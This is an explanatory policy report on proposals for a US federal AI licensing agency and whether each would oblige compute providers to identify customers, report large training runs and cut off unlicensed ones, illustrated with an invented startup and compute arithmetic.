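# Proposals for a New Federal AI Licensing Agency and Whether They Cover Compute Providers

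## What does it mean for an AI licensing agency to cover compute providers?

An AI licensing agency is a government body that companies would need permission from before training, releasing or selling an advanced AI system. Since 2023, members of Congress, companies and scholars have proposed several versions of one for the United States. As of December 2026, no such agency exists, and Congress has not enacted any bill to create one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. AI legislation in general has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

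An AI licensing agency would most obviously regulate developers, the companies that train the models. Training takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and several leading developers rent nearly all of theirs from other companies, called compute providers. A licensing law covers compute providers to the extent that it gives them their own duties, which the agency can enforce against them directly.

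### Licenses, registrations and approvals

A state tests drivers before giving them a license, and driving without one is an offense even if nobody gets hurt. Registration is less demanding than licensing because a company gives the government information and can operate without waiting for approval. For example, foreign food plants must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they ship to the United States, but the FDA warns that registration "does not denote approval" of the plant or its products.

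Approval regulation applies to the product. For example, the maker of a new drug has to show that the drug meets a standard before selling it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, traces this requirement to a 1938 law. Before that, regulators removed harmful drugs after they had gone on sale. Some other products that the FDA oversees still need no review before sale.

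Federal law uses the word "license" broadly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions, it includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. Whether an AI bill uses the word therefore matters less than whether a company must wait for permission, and to do what. A single bill could license the developer, require approval of each model and require the data center only to register.

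The agency can take two forms. A freestanding agency sits outside the existing departments, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors. An in-department regulator has its own powers but belongs to a larger department. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and pilots, is part of the Department of Transportation.

### Compute and the companies that supply it

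Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Egan and Heim (2023) estimate in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than hardware prices had fallen. It is therefore impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centers.

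A compute provider is a company that owns large data centers or rents out their processing power, and a compute customer is a person or company that rents it. The best-known providers are big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips. Some developers, such as Meta, own data centers and use them mostly for their own work.

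Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. They rented nearly all of this compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

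"Compute provider" is hard to define because companies' roles overlap. Google rents chips to Anthropic and supplies its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. It also rents capacity from SpaceX, which trains its own models. Meta owns an enormous number of chips and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, has signed deals to rent more. Google, SpaceX and Meta would all be hard to classify under a law that sorted companies into developers and cloud providers.

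*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a compute provider by what it supplies, and treats the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers as the provider. The definition covers infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage and networks and run their own software on them. It excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, such as a chatbot subscription. It also covers companies that supply compute only to themselves, because otherwise a developer could escape the rules by labeling its own use internal. A few months earlier, Egan and Heim had suggested that covering in-house compute could be desirable but that the question needed more research.

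### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to exclude small users, such as a student who rents one chip for a weekend. A compute threshold is a number above which a model or a data center falls under a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the operations used in training, with a fixed value, such as 10^26, and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

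That figure, a one followed by 26 zeros, became the usual American threshold through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump has since revoked the order, but California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on frontier developers, still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats 10^26 as a starting point, to rise over time so that it covers only a small number of systems.

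A data center has no fixed total of operations, so a threshold for one has to measure its speed instead. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used both measures. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they also cost more than $100 million to train, and it covered computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only a fraction of the maximum.

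Compute providers can calculate total operations from their existing billing data, because they bill by the chip-hour and, as Egan and Heim point out, chip-hours can be converted into total operations.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts at each question. None of the training-compute rules compared in that paper imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model, so a customer could rent a huge number of chips to run a powerful model without coming near a training threshold.

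### Five questions about coverage

Laws can cover compute providers thinly or thoroughly. Five questions separate the thin versions from the thorough ones:

1. Does the compute provider have any duty of its own? If only developers have duties, the answers to the other four are usually no as well.
2. Must it identify its customers, and are domestic ones included? This is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, like the one that makes a bank ask for identification before it opens an account. The seller must establish who its customers are, keep records and report suspicious ones. Biden's order envisaged such checks for foreign customers only.
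3. Must it report its facilities or large uses of them? Without such reports the agency may not know where the big clusters are or when somebody has started a very large run.
4. Must it refuse or stop service to an unlicensed customer? A provider can cut off rented chips at any moment, which no government can do to chips that a developer has already bought and installed.
5. Can the agency inspect the provider and penalize it? A duty that nobody can check or punish is close to a request.

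Two California bills illustrate the two approaches. SB 53 places duties only on developers. They must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework, but these provisions don't apply to the companies that rent them chips. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this among the main differences between SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, which would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

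Under SB 1047, the operator of a large cluster had to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer, foreign or domestic, that used enough compute to train a covered model. It also had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and check again each time the customer came back for more compute. The operator had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request, which is weaker than a duty to report. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly, though the section did not specify when it should. The bill created no license for the operator to check.

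The maximum penalties were higher for developers than for operators. An operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm faced up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model. For a covered model trained from scratch, that limit would have exceeded $10 million for a first violation.

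### An invented case

Suppose Congress has made it illegal to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a license, and a startup called Tern Labs does not have one. Tern rents 50,000 AI chips from a cloud company for ninety days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100 in a large training run, the chips together perform 2 × 10^19 a second and cross the threshold on day 58. At two dollars per chip-hour, Tern pays the cloud company about $216 million for the full ninety days.

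Under a law that binds only developers, Tern breaks the law as soon as training starts, but the cloud company does not. The cloud company's billing staff know how many chips Tern is using and for how many hours, but nobody there has to calculate the total computing power used, ask about a license or call the agency. The agency finds out if Tern reports itself, an employee talks or the model is released. By then the trained model is a set of files that Tern can copy and send anywhere. The agency can still fine Tern, but Tern may have no money left after paying for the chips.

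Suppose the law also covers the cloud company, with a yes to all five questions. Before providing the chips, the company has to find out who Tern is, ask what the chips are for and check for a license. It finds none and refuses the order. Tern might lie and claim that it only wants to run an existing model for paying users. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably develop ways to catch this, since basic technical data on how the hardware is working should help distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model. They also admit that making such methods hard to evade is an open problem. If the cloud company catches Tern on day 20, when the run is about a third of the way to the threshold, it can stop the run and report it.

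Partial coverage would still let Tern rent the compute in several ways. If the law requires identity checks only for foreign customers, Tern, an American startup, would never face one. If the cloud company has to identify Tern but not refuse it, the company may know what Tern is doing and keep renting to it. If the fine for ignoring the rules is $50,000, the company has little reason to turn down a $216 million order. Tern could also split the order evenly among three clouds, each of which would see only about 5 × 10^25 operations over the ninety days. Nobody could add up the total unless all three had to report large uses to the same agency, with a reporting threshold well below 10^26 operations.

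Identity checks don't help if Tern raises enough money to build its own data center, because no outside compute provider can then question it or switch off the chips. The agency would be most likely to notice if owners of very large data centers had to report them, even if they don't rent to anyone else.

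## Why would a licensing agency need compute providers?

A licensing agency can punish a developer for training a model without a license only if it learns about the training, and a developer that means to break the law is unlikely to report itself. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips, should check their customers as banks do. In 2024, Heim and colleagues added that providers could also check for licenses and cut off customers without one.

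*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to police than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control where researchers work. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. Two customers cannot use the same capacity at once, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in a building with an enormous power supply. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

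Training is also a good time for an agency to intervene. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so an agency that waited until release might have to search for copies on many ordinary servers.

These papers describe the AI industry of 2023 and early 2024. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached at the time. Heim and colleagues built their scheme on Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. The premise that few companies matter has held up better. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* still predicted that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If so, each provider would need to thoroughly check very few customers.

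### The customer applies

Heim and colleagues propose giving compute providers duties like those governments already impose on airlines, which must identify passengers, keep records and refuse to board some people. A 2024 Senate bill, S. 5616, included a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement for compute providers.

Suppose Congress has required a license to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and told compute providers to check that customers have one. Tern Labs, an invented startup, asks a cloud company for 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 120 days.

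Egan and Heim point out that chips are scarce and that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so Tern has to request chips well in advance. This gives the cloud company time to ask what Tern wants them for before providing access.

The cloud company would also have to establish who Tern is. Egan and Heim would have it collect proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. It would also need the name, birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of every beneficial owner, which roughly means anyone who controls Tern or owns at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would then check these details against government registries and sanctions lists.

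Shell companies would make it harder for a cloud company to identify its customers. Egan and Heim hoped a federal rule due to start in January 2024 would help, because it would make American companies tell the Treasury who owned them. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, so a cloud company would have to do more itself to find out who owns its customers.

### Estimating the compute

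The cloud company next works out whether the order could reach the threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that needs only billing, allocation and usage records:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of use

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Utilization is the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% and Heim and colleagues 34%, so a cautious provider might use 40%. There are 10,368,000 seconds in 120 days. For Tern's order, that gives:

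20,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 10,368,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10^25 operations

Tern would probably stay under the threshold, but the cloud company can't be sure. If Tern's engineers raised utilization to 49%, the run would cross 10^26. If they trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, the same rental at 40% utilization would reach about 1.6 × 10^26.

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies keep counting the compute a customer uses after the rental starts, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. At 40% utilization, Tern would set off the first warning around day 73 and the second around day 117, just before the rental ends. If Tern then asked for another four weeks, the cloud company would know that the extension would take Tern over the threshold.

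The number of chips at which a customer would need a license depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and utilization rate. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilization. If each chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, the customer would need only about 38,000. A customer with 45,000 chips would therefore need a license under the second estimate but not the first, so the agency would have to publish the speeds and utilization rates that providers must use.

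The formula also counts everything Tern does with the chips, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim say that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A rental of 10^26 operations is therefore a good reason to ask Tern questions, but it doesn't prove that Tern has trained a model above the threshold.

### License, report and cut-off

Tern's order could be large enough to require a license, so the cloud company checks whether Tern has one. If not, Tern can apply for one, or declare that it will train several smaller models and let the cloud company check this against Tern's actual usage. Sastry and colleagues think cloud companies should not decide for themselves who gets large amounts of compute, because they earn money by selling it. On that view, the agency sets the conditions and the cloud company applies them.

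Proposals differ on how much cloud companies should report. Egan and Heim would have them report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, such as those whose source of funds is unclear. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, though they accept that regulators may want reports on every very large training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which deals with export controls, proposes a report every six months on each customer's total compute. That would be useful for an audit but too infrequent for licensing, since Tern's whole rental could fall between two reports.

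The last step is for the provider to refuse the order, limit it or stop it partway through. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to deny unverified users compute above a threshold, and having regulators inspect the providers' customer records and usage logs.

A compute provider can easily cut off a customer, but the government has limited legal power to make it do so. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the government had no explicit authority to require an American provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that somebody might later misuse, and that it had even less power over domestic customers. They wanted Congress to create that authority and give customers a way to appeal.

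### What the provider can and cannot see

A cloud company can do most of this without reading Tern's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of several. The table summarizes what they found.

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
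| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity inside each machine | Some do | A closer estimate of operations | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
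| Code, training data, the model itself | No | What the model is and how the customer built it | Providers can't normally look |

The third and fourth rows are less reliable than the second. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues describe, software sorted AI jobs by model design, choosing from ten designs, with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs are more varied. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

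The last row shows a limit of license checks. If Tern's license required it to test the model for dangerous abilities, the cloud company could not tell whether Tern had run the tests. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses security features built into the chips, will eventually let customers prove such facts without exposing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

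### Ways around the check

Tern could split a run among several clouds, much as some bank customers split a large cash deposit into smaller ones. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a federal crime known as structuring.

Heim and colleagues replied that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers, and few providers can rent out a share that large. This argument is good for a run of 10^27 operations but poor for one of 1.5 × 10^26, which needs only two providers. Splitting is also getting easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods let separate groups of chips work on one model while exchanging data less often.

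Having providers report to the agency at a lower threshold would help more. If the reporting threshold were 10^25 operations, for example, a developer would have to split a run above 10^26 among more than ten providers to hide it. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information with each other but warned that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can exchange. Reporting to an agency should avoid much of that problem.

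Providers would need to report how fast each customer uses compute, as well as the total. A developer could keep its total at each provider low by training for a month with one and then moving the half-finished model to another. Heim and colleagues point out that the rate of use would still show that the developer was working at frontier scale.

Cloud companies' records also omit chips that developers own, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies as one of the main gaps in those records. Heim and colleagues, who count such owners as compute providers, acknowledge that a company checking itself has reason to cheat, a problem that also arises when a cloud company develops AI. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections and perhaps licenses for compute providers themselves. The agency would first have to find the chips, and for that Sastry and colleagues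 propose a registry where manufacturers and sellers would record every transfer of advanced AI chips. These ideas are useful, but the agency would do the checking itself.

Foreign data centers would be even harder to regulate, because Tern's engineers could rent chips in another country remotely. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins say that countries that host AI data centers are probably better placed to impose rules on AI than countries that don't. In 2023 American companies owned most of the world's large data centers, according to Egan and Heim, so a rule that applied to those companies abroad would have a broad reach. It could also send customers to their foreign rivals. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. They concede that this could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the allies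 kept their lead in chips.

### When compute is a poor guide to danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so more models with that ability fall below a fixed compute threshold each year. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in a few very large models, which gives others some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

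*The Closing Window* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Sastry and colleagues' reply does little to address the second condition. If a model trained with 10^25 operations becomes dangerous in a few years, the agency will have to lower the threshold and check many more customers.

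Some specialized models are already far below the compute threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because somebody could use them to design weapons. A compute provider would struggle to apply such a rule. At two dollars per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost roughly $140,000, so many customers would reach the threshold, and the provider can't see which of them are training on biological data.

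Training thresholds also miss customers who only run finished models. A provider can count their chips just as easily, so the agency could require reports on any very large rental, whatever its purpose. Smaller users are harder to track. *Beyond Training* contrasts the few large customers who commit to long training jobs with the many small, often automated requests that arrive when people use a model. Most of those people pay the developer for access, so the provider sees only the developer's account and can't identify them.

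*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that cloud companies might instead look for suspicious patterns to detect misuse that takes an unusual amount of compute, such as searching software for security flaws. But the paper expresses doubt that such use will always stand out.

### Customer privacy

Privacy objections are strongest against schemes that would give access to customers' files. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) raises significant First and Fourth Amendment concerns about schemes that require access to encrypted user data or make providers build tools to decrypt it. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids these concerns because it relies on identity documents, chip types and chip-hours.

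Their scheme would also leave ordinary users alone. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, well beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory. They calculated that figure for a run of only 2 × 10^25 operations. On their assumptions, 10^26 operations would have cost about $520 million, and even at two dollars per chip-hour the cost is about $140 million.

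Reports from compute providers could also reveal large customers' secrets. Developers increasingly refuse to say how much compute their models took, because the figure helps rivals estimate what it would cost to copy the models. An agency that collected these figures from every provider would be an attractive target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping code and data out of the reports doesn't solve this, so the agency would need very good security.

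### The gaps that would remain

Compute providers would be most useful against an American developer that rents chips in the United States and does not report to the agency. They could tell the agency about a large training run before it finished, show when a developer had understated its compute, and stop the run within minutes. If every provider reported, the agency could probably also catch most attempts to split a large run among providers.

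The agency would also have to supervise the providers. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Checking customers is expensive for banks. They and other financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022. Compute providers should spend much less, since they would have so few customers to investigate.

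The agency would still need inspectors for privately owned clusters and agreements with other governments for foreign ones. It would also need rules that don't depend on compute for small but dangerous models. Even with a customer like Tern, a cloud company could confirm that the license was valid and that the rental stayed within the license's limits, but the agency would have to find out for itself whether Tern had done the safety work the license required.

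## What did the first licensing proposals ask for?

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the federal government should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier. Microsoft and several senators published their own plans over the next few months, but only Microsoft also proposed licensing data centers.

### Altman's testimony

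At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman said he would first "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He would also write safety standards that a model must meet before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would check whether models met the standards.

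When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems would need a license, Altman said the easiest threshold to set was an amount of training compute, which could move up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023. He also hoped that startups, researchers and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

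In this plan, Altman used compute only to decide which developers needed a license. He proposed no duties for the companies that rented chips to those developers, so the answer to all five coverage questions is no.

Several senators supported a federal AI agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company released a product to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterward. Christina Montgomery of IBM said "I don't think so" when Graham asked whether Congress should create an agency, though she acknowledged that some AI tools might need a license. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and thought existing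 regulators could enforce many of them.

The two senators who ran the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, also had doubts. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around" them unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise.

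### Microsoft's blueprint

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's proposal and added a second license. Its president, Brad Smith, proposed in *Governing AI* (2023) that a new regulator license both highly capable models and the operators of the data centers behind them. He argued that because such models depend on huge, specialized data centers, those centers are a good place to enforce the rules.

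The blueprint describes a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, that Microsoft built solely for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips when it opened. Under Smith's plan, OpenAI would need a license to develop a highly capable model there. It would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities and have outside experts test the model before release. Microsoft would need its own license to operate the data center, and would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly for compliance with export controls, to get it. OpenAI would also have to make sure Microsoft had this license, a duty Smith called "know your cloud".

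A developer could still build its own data center if it met the same standards. Tern Labs, the invented startup, would need an operator's license even if it bought all its own chips, which closes one of the gaps in that example.

The blueprint is inconsistent about which data centers need a license. Smith applies the requirement to those used for "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, but a chart a few pages earlier refers to a license for "training and deployment". Microsoft probably meant to include training, since Smith also wanted the regulator to be told about large training runs. Congress would have had to clarify this, because some clusters train models that then run elsewhere.

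Smith's answers to the five coverage questions vary a lot in firmness:

| Coverage question | Microsoft's answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Does the compute provider have its own duties? | Yes. It needs a license and must keep meeting the regulator's requirements. |
| Must it identify its customers? | In some cases, such as sensitive uses. Smith does not limit this to foreign customers. |
| Must it report facilities or large uses? | It would have to apply for a license for its data centers. Reporting large uses is "one possible approach". |
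| Must it refuse or stop an unlicensed customer? | Smith does not say. |
| Can the agency inspect and penalize it? | Smith gives no details, but a regulator that grants licenses could presumably refuse them. |

Smith's KYC duty is narrower than Egan and Heim's. He was mainly concerned with people who use a finished model, not those who rent chips to train one, and he left open whether the developer, the application maker or the cloud company should collect users' details. He added that cloud companies with KYC procedures could help reassure the regulator that developers had the right licenses. This is close to the license check that Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024, but Smith did not explain what a cloud company should do if a developer had no license.

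He was clearer about AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. They would run only in licensed data centers, and the data center's operator would have to be able to intervene if the system's own controls, which he called "safety brakes", failed. The blueprint does not apply this requirement to an unlicensed training run.

Like Altman, Smith preferred a threshold based on capabilities. He accepted that regulators might have to start with a compute threshold, but he named no figure and wanted to replace it quickly.

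Microsoft asked for a license it could easily afford, and Marcus had warned at the hearing that heavy rules can keep small companies out. Still, the plan would have put real obligations on Microsoft's own cloud business, but it was vague enough that those obligations could have been weakened considerably before becoming law.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI bill. Despite their doubts in May, they began it with a licensing requirement. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the requirement would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would run the licensing system and could audit applicants. To qualify, developers would need programs for managing risks, testing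 models before release, handling data properly and reporting harmful incidents.

The senators used "license" and "register" almost interchangeably. They called the system a licensing regime, but the main duty they set out was for companies to register. The conditions and audits suggest that they wanted a true license, which a company could fail to get. They did not specify whether a company would need it before training a model or only before releasing one. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, assumed that developers would need it while building the model. If it applied only to release, Tern could legally finish its training run without a license and would need one only to release the model.

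The framework addresses some of the concerns the senators had raised in May. Staff of the oversight body would face strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" of officials moving to industry jobs. In line with Hawley's preference for lawsuits, people harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. The framework does not address Blumenthal's concern about resources, as it includes nothing on the body's budget or how it would recruit scientists.

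The framework puts no duty on cloud companies, and the answer to all five coverage questions is again no. It does not mention cloud companies, data centers or a compute threshold. Hardware comes up only in the national security section, where the senators wanted export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. A cloud company that shipped chips abroad would have to obey those controls like any other exporter. It would not have to identify customers who rented its chips in the United States, and the senators did not address foreign customers who use American chips over the internet.

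Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quotes Smith calling the framework "a strong and positive step", although the framework left out the data center license he had proposed in May. The Center for AI Policy also supported the framework and suggested several additions, including numerical thresholds for deciding which models need a license and a fast-track exemption for clearly harmless models. It also wanted a registry of powerful AI chips, like the one that Sastry and colleagues later proposed, though a registry of owners would not show who was renting the chips.

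CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that its director had already told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. CSET added that a licensing system would first need definitions of the harms developers must prevent. The framework left most of those definitions for later. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

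### Two commissions for digital platforms

Other senators wanted a regulator for large technology companies that would oversee AI among other things. Two days after Altman's testimony, Senator Michael Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. Welch, who had sponsored an earlier version in the House, said at Altman's hearing that Congress could not keep up with technology. He compared the proposed commission to those Congress had created for railroads and for Wall Street.

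Senator Bennet's office explains in its *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) that AI could magnify the harms caused by digital platforms. The bill's definition of an "algorithmic process" includes AI that generates content, so the commission could have regulated some chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 (S 1671)* classifies the businesses covered as intermediaries, such as sites for users' posts and online marketplaces. Cloud companies fit that category poorly, because a company that rents 20,000 chips to a single developer is hardly acting as an intermediary.

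Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* in July. It included a license only for "dominant" platforms, and Graham's office gave Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. The new commission could revoke a license for what the bill calls "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct", according to an analysis in Tech Policy Press.

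Google and Amazon are also two of the biggest compute providers, so the commission might have ended up licensing companies that rent out a great deal of AI compute, though not for that reason. The Milken Institute explains that a platform's dominance would depend on a combination of its annual sales and its monthly active users in the United States, neither of which measures compute. CoreWeave rents chips to a fairly small number of business customers, so it would be unlikely to count as dominant by monthly users. A license aimed at online platforms would not necessarily require even Amazon to check who was training models in its data centers.

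### From a license to a testing program

By 2025 the companies had become less supportive of licensing. In May of that year, Altman, Smith and the chief executives of the chipmaker AMD and of CoreWeave appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, and all four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford as saying that Altman now thought it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. In September 2026, Altman did call the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026), but that review was voluntary.

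In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would still make oversight mandatory, but without a license or an independent oversight body. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a program for testing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

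The bill is weaker than pre-market approval, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it that way. Under approval regulation, the government could refuse to allow a model's release. This bill sets no standard that a model has to meet. A developer must cooperate with the tests and then receives a report on the risks, but nothing in the bill stops it from releasing a model that did badly. The bill also bans only release outside the company, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally as long as it took part in the program.

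The minimum fine probably wouldn't hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update says it would. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, which would cost about $82 million a day at two dollars per chip-hour. The minimum fine would add little more than 1% to that. It would matter much more to a startup like Tern. The bill sets no maximum, so a large company could face a higher fine.

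The compute threshold would be hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The threshold would therefore probably fall behind as algorithms improve.

### Why the senators changed course

The sponsors gave no reason for replacing the independent body with a program at the Department of Energy. In the statements Biometric Update quotes, Hawley said the bill would leave Congress and the public better informed, and Blumenthal said a federal entity would be "on the lookout" for threats. Neither compared the bill with their earlier framework. Biometric Update points out that the department has expertise in national security research and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which would make it a practical choice for testing large models.

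The text of the bill suggests another reason. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results to guide later regulation. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight that covers licensing requirements, and could call for a new agency or a new office within an existing one. The senators had postponed the license without ruling it out. Politics may also have mattered. FedScoop contrasted the bill with President Trump's move away from the Biden administration's safety-centered approach, and a temporary testing program may have seemed easier to pass than a permanent regulator.

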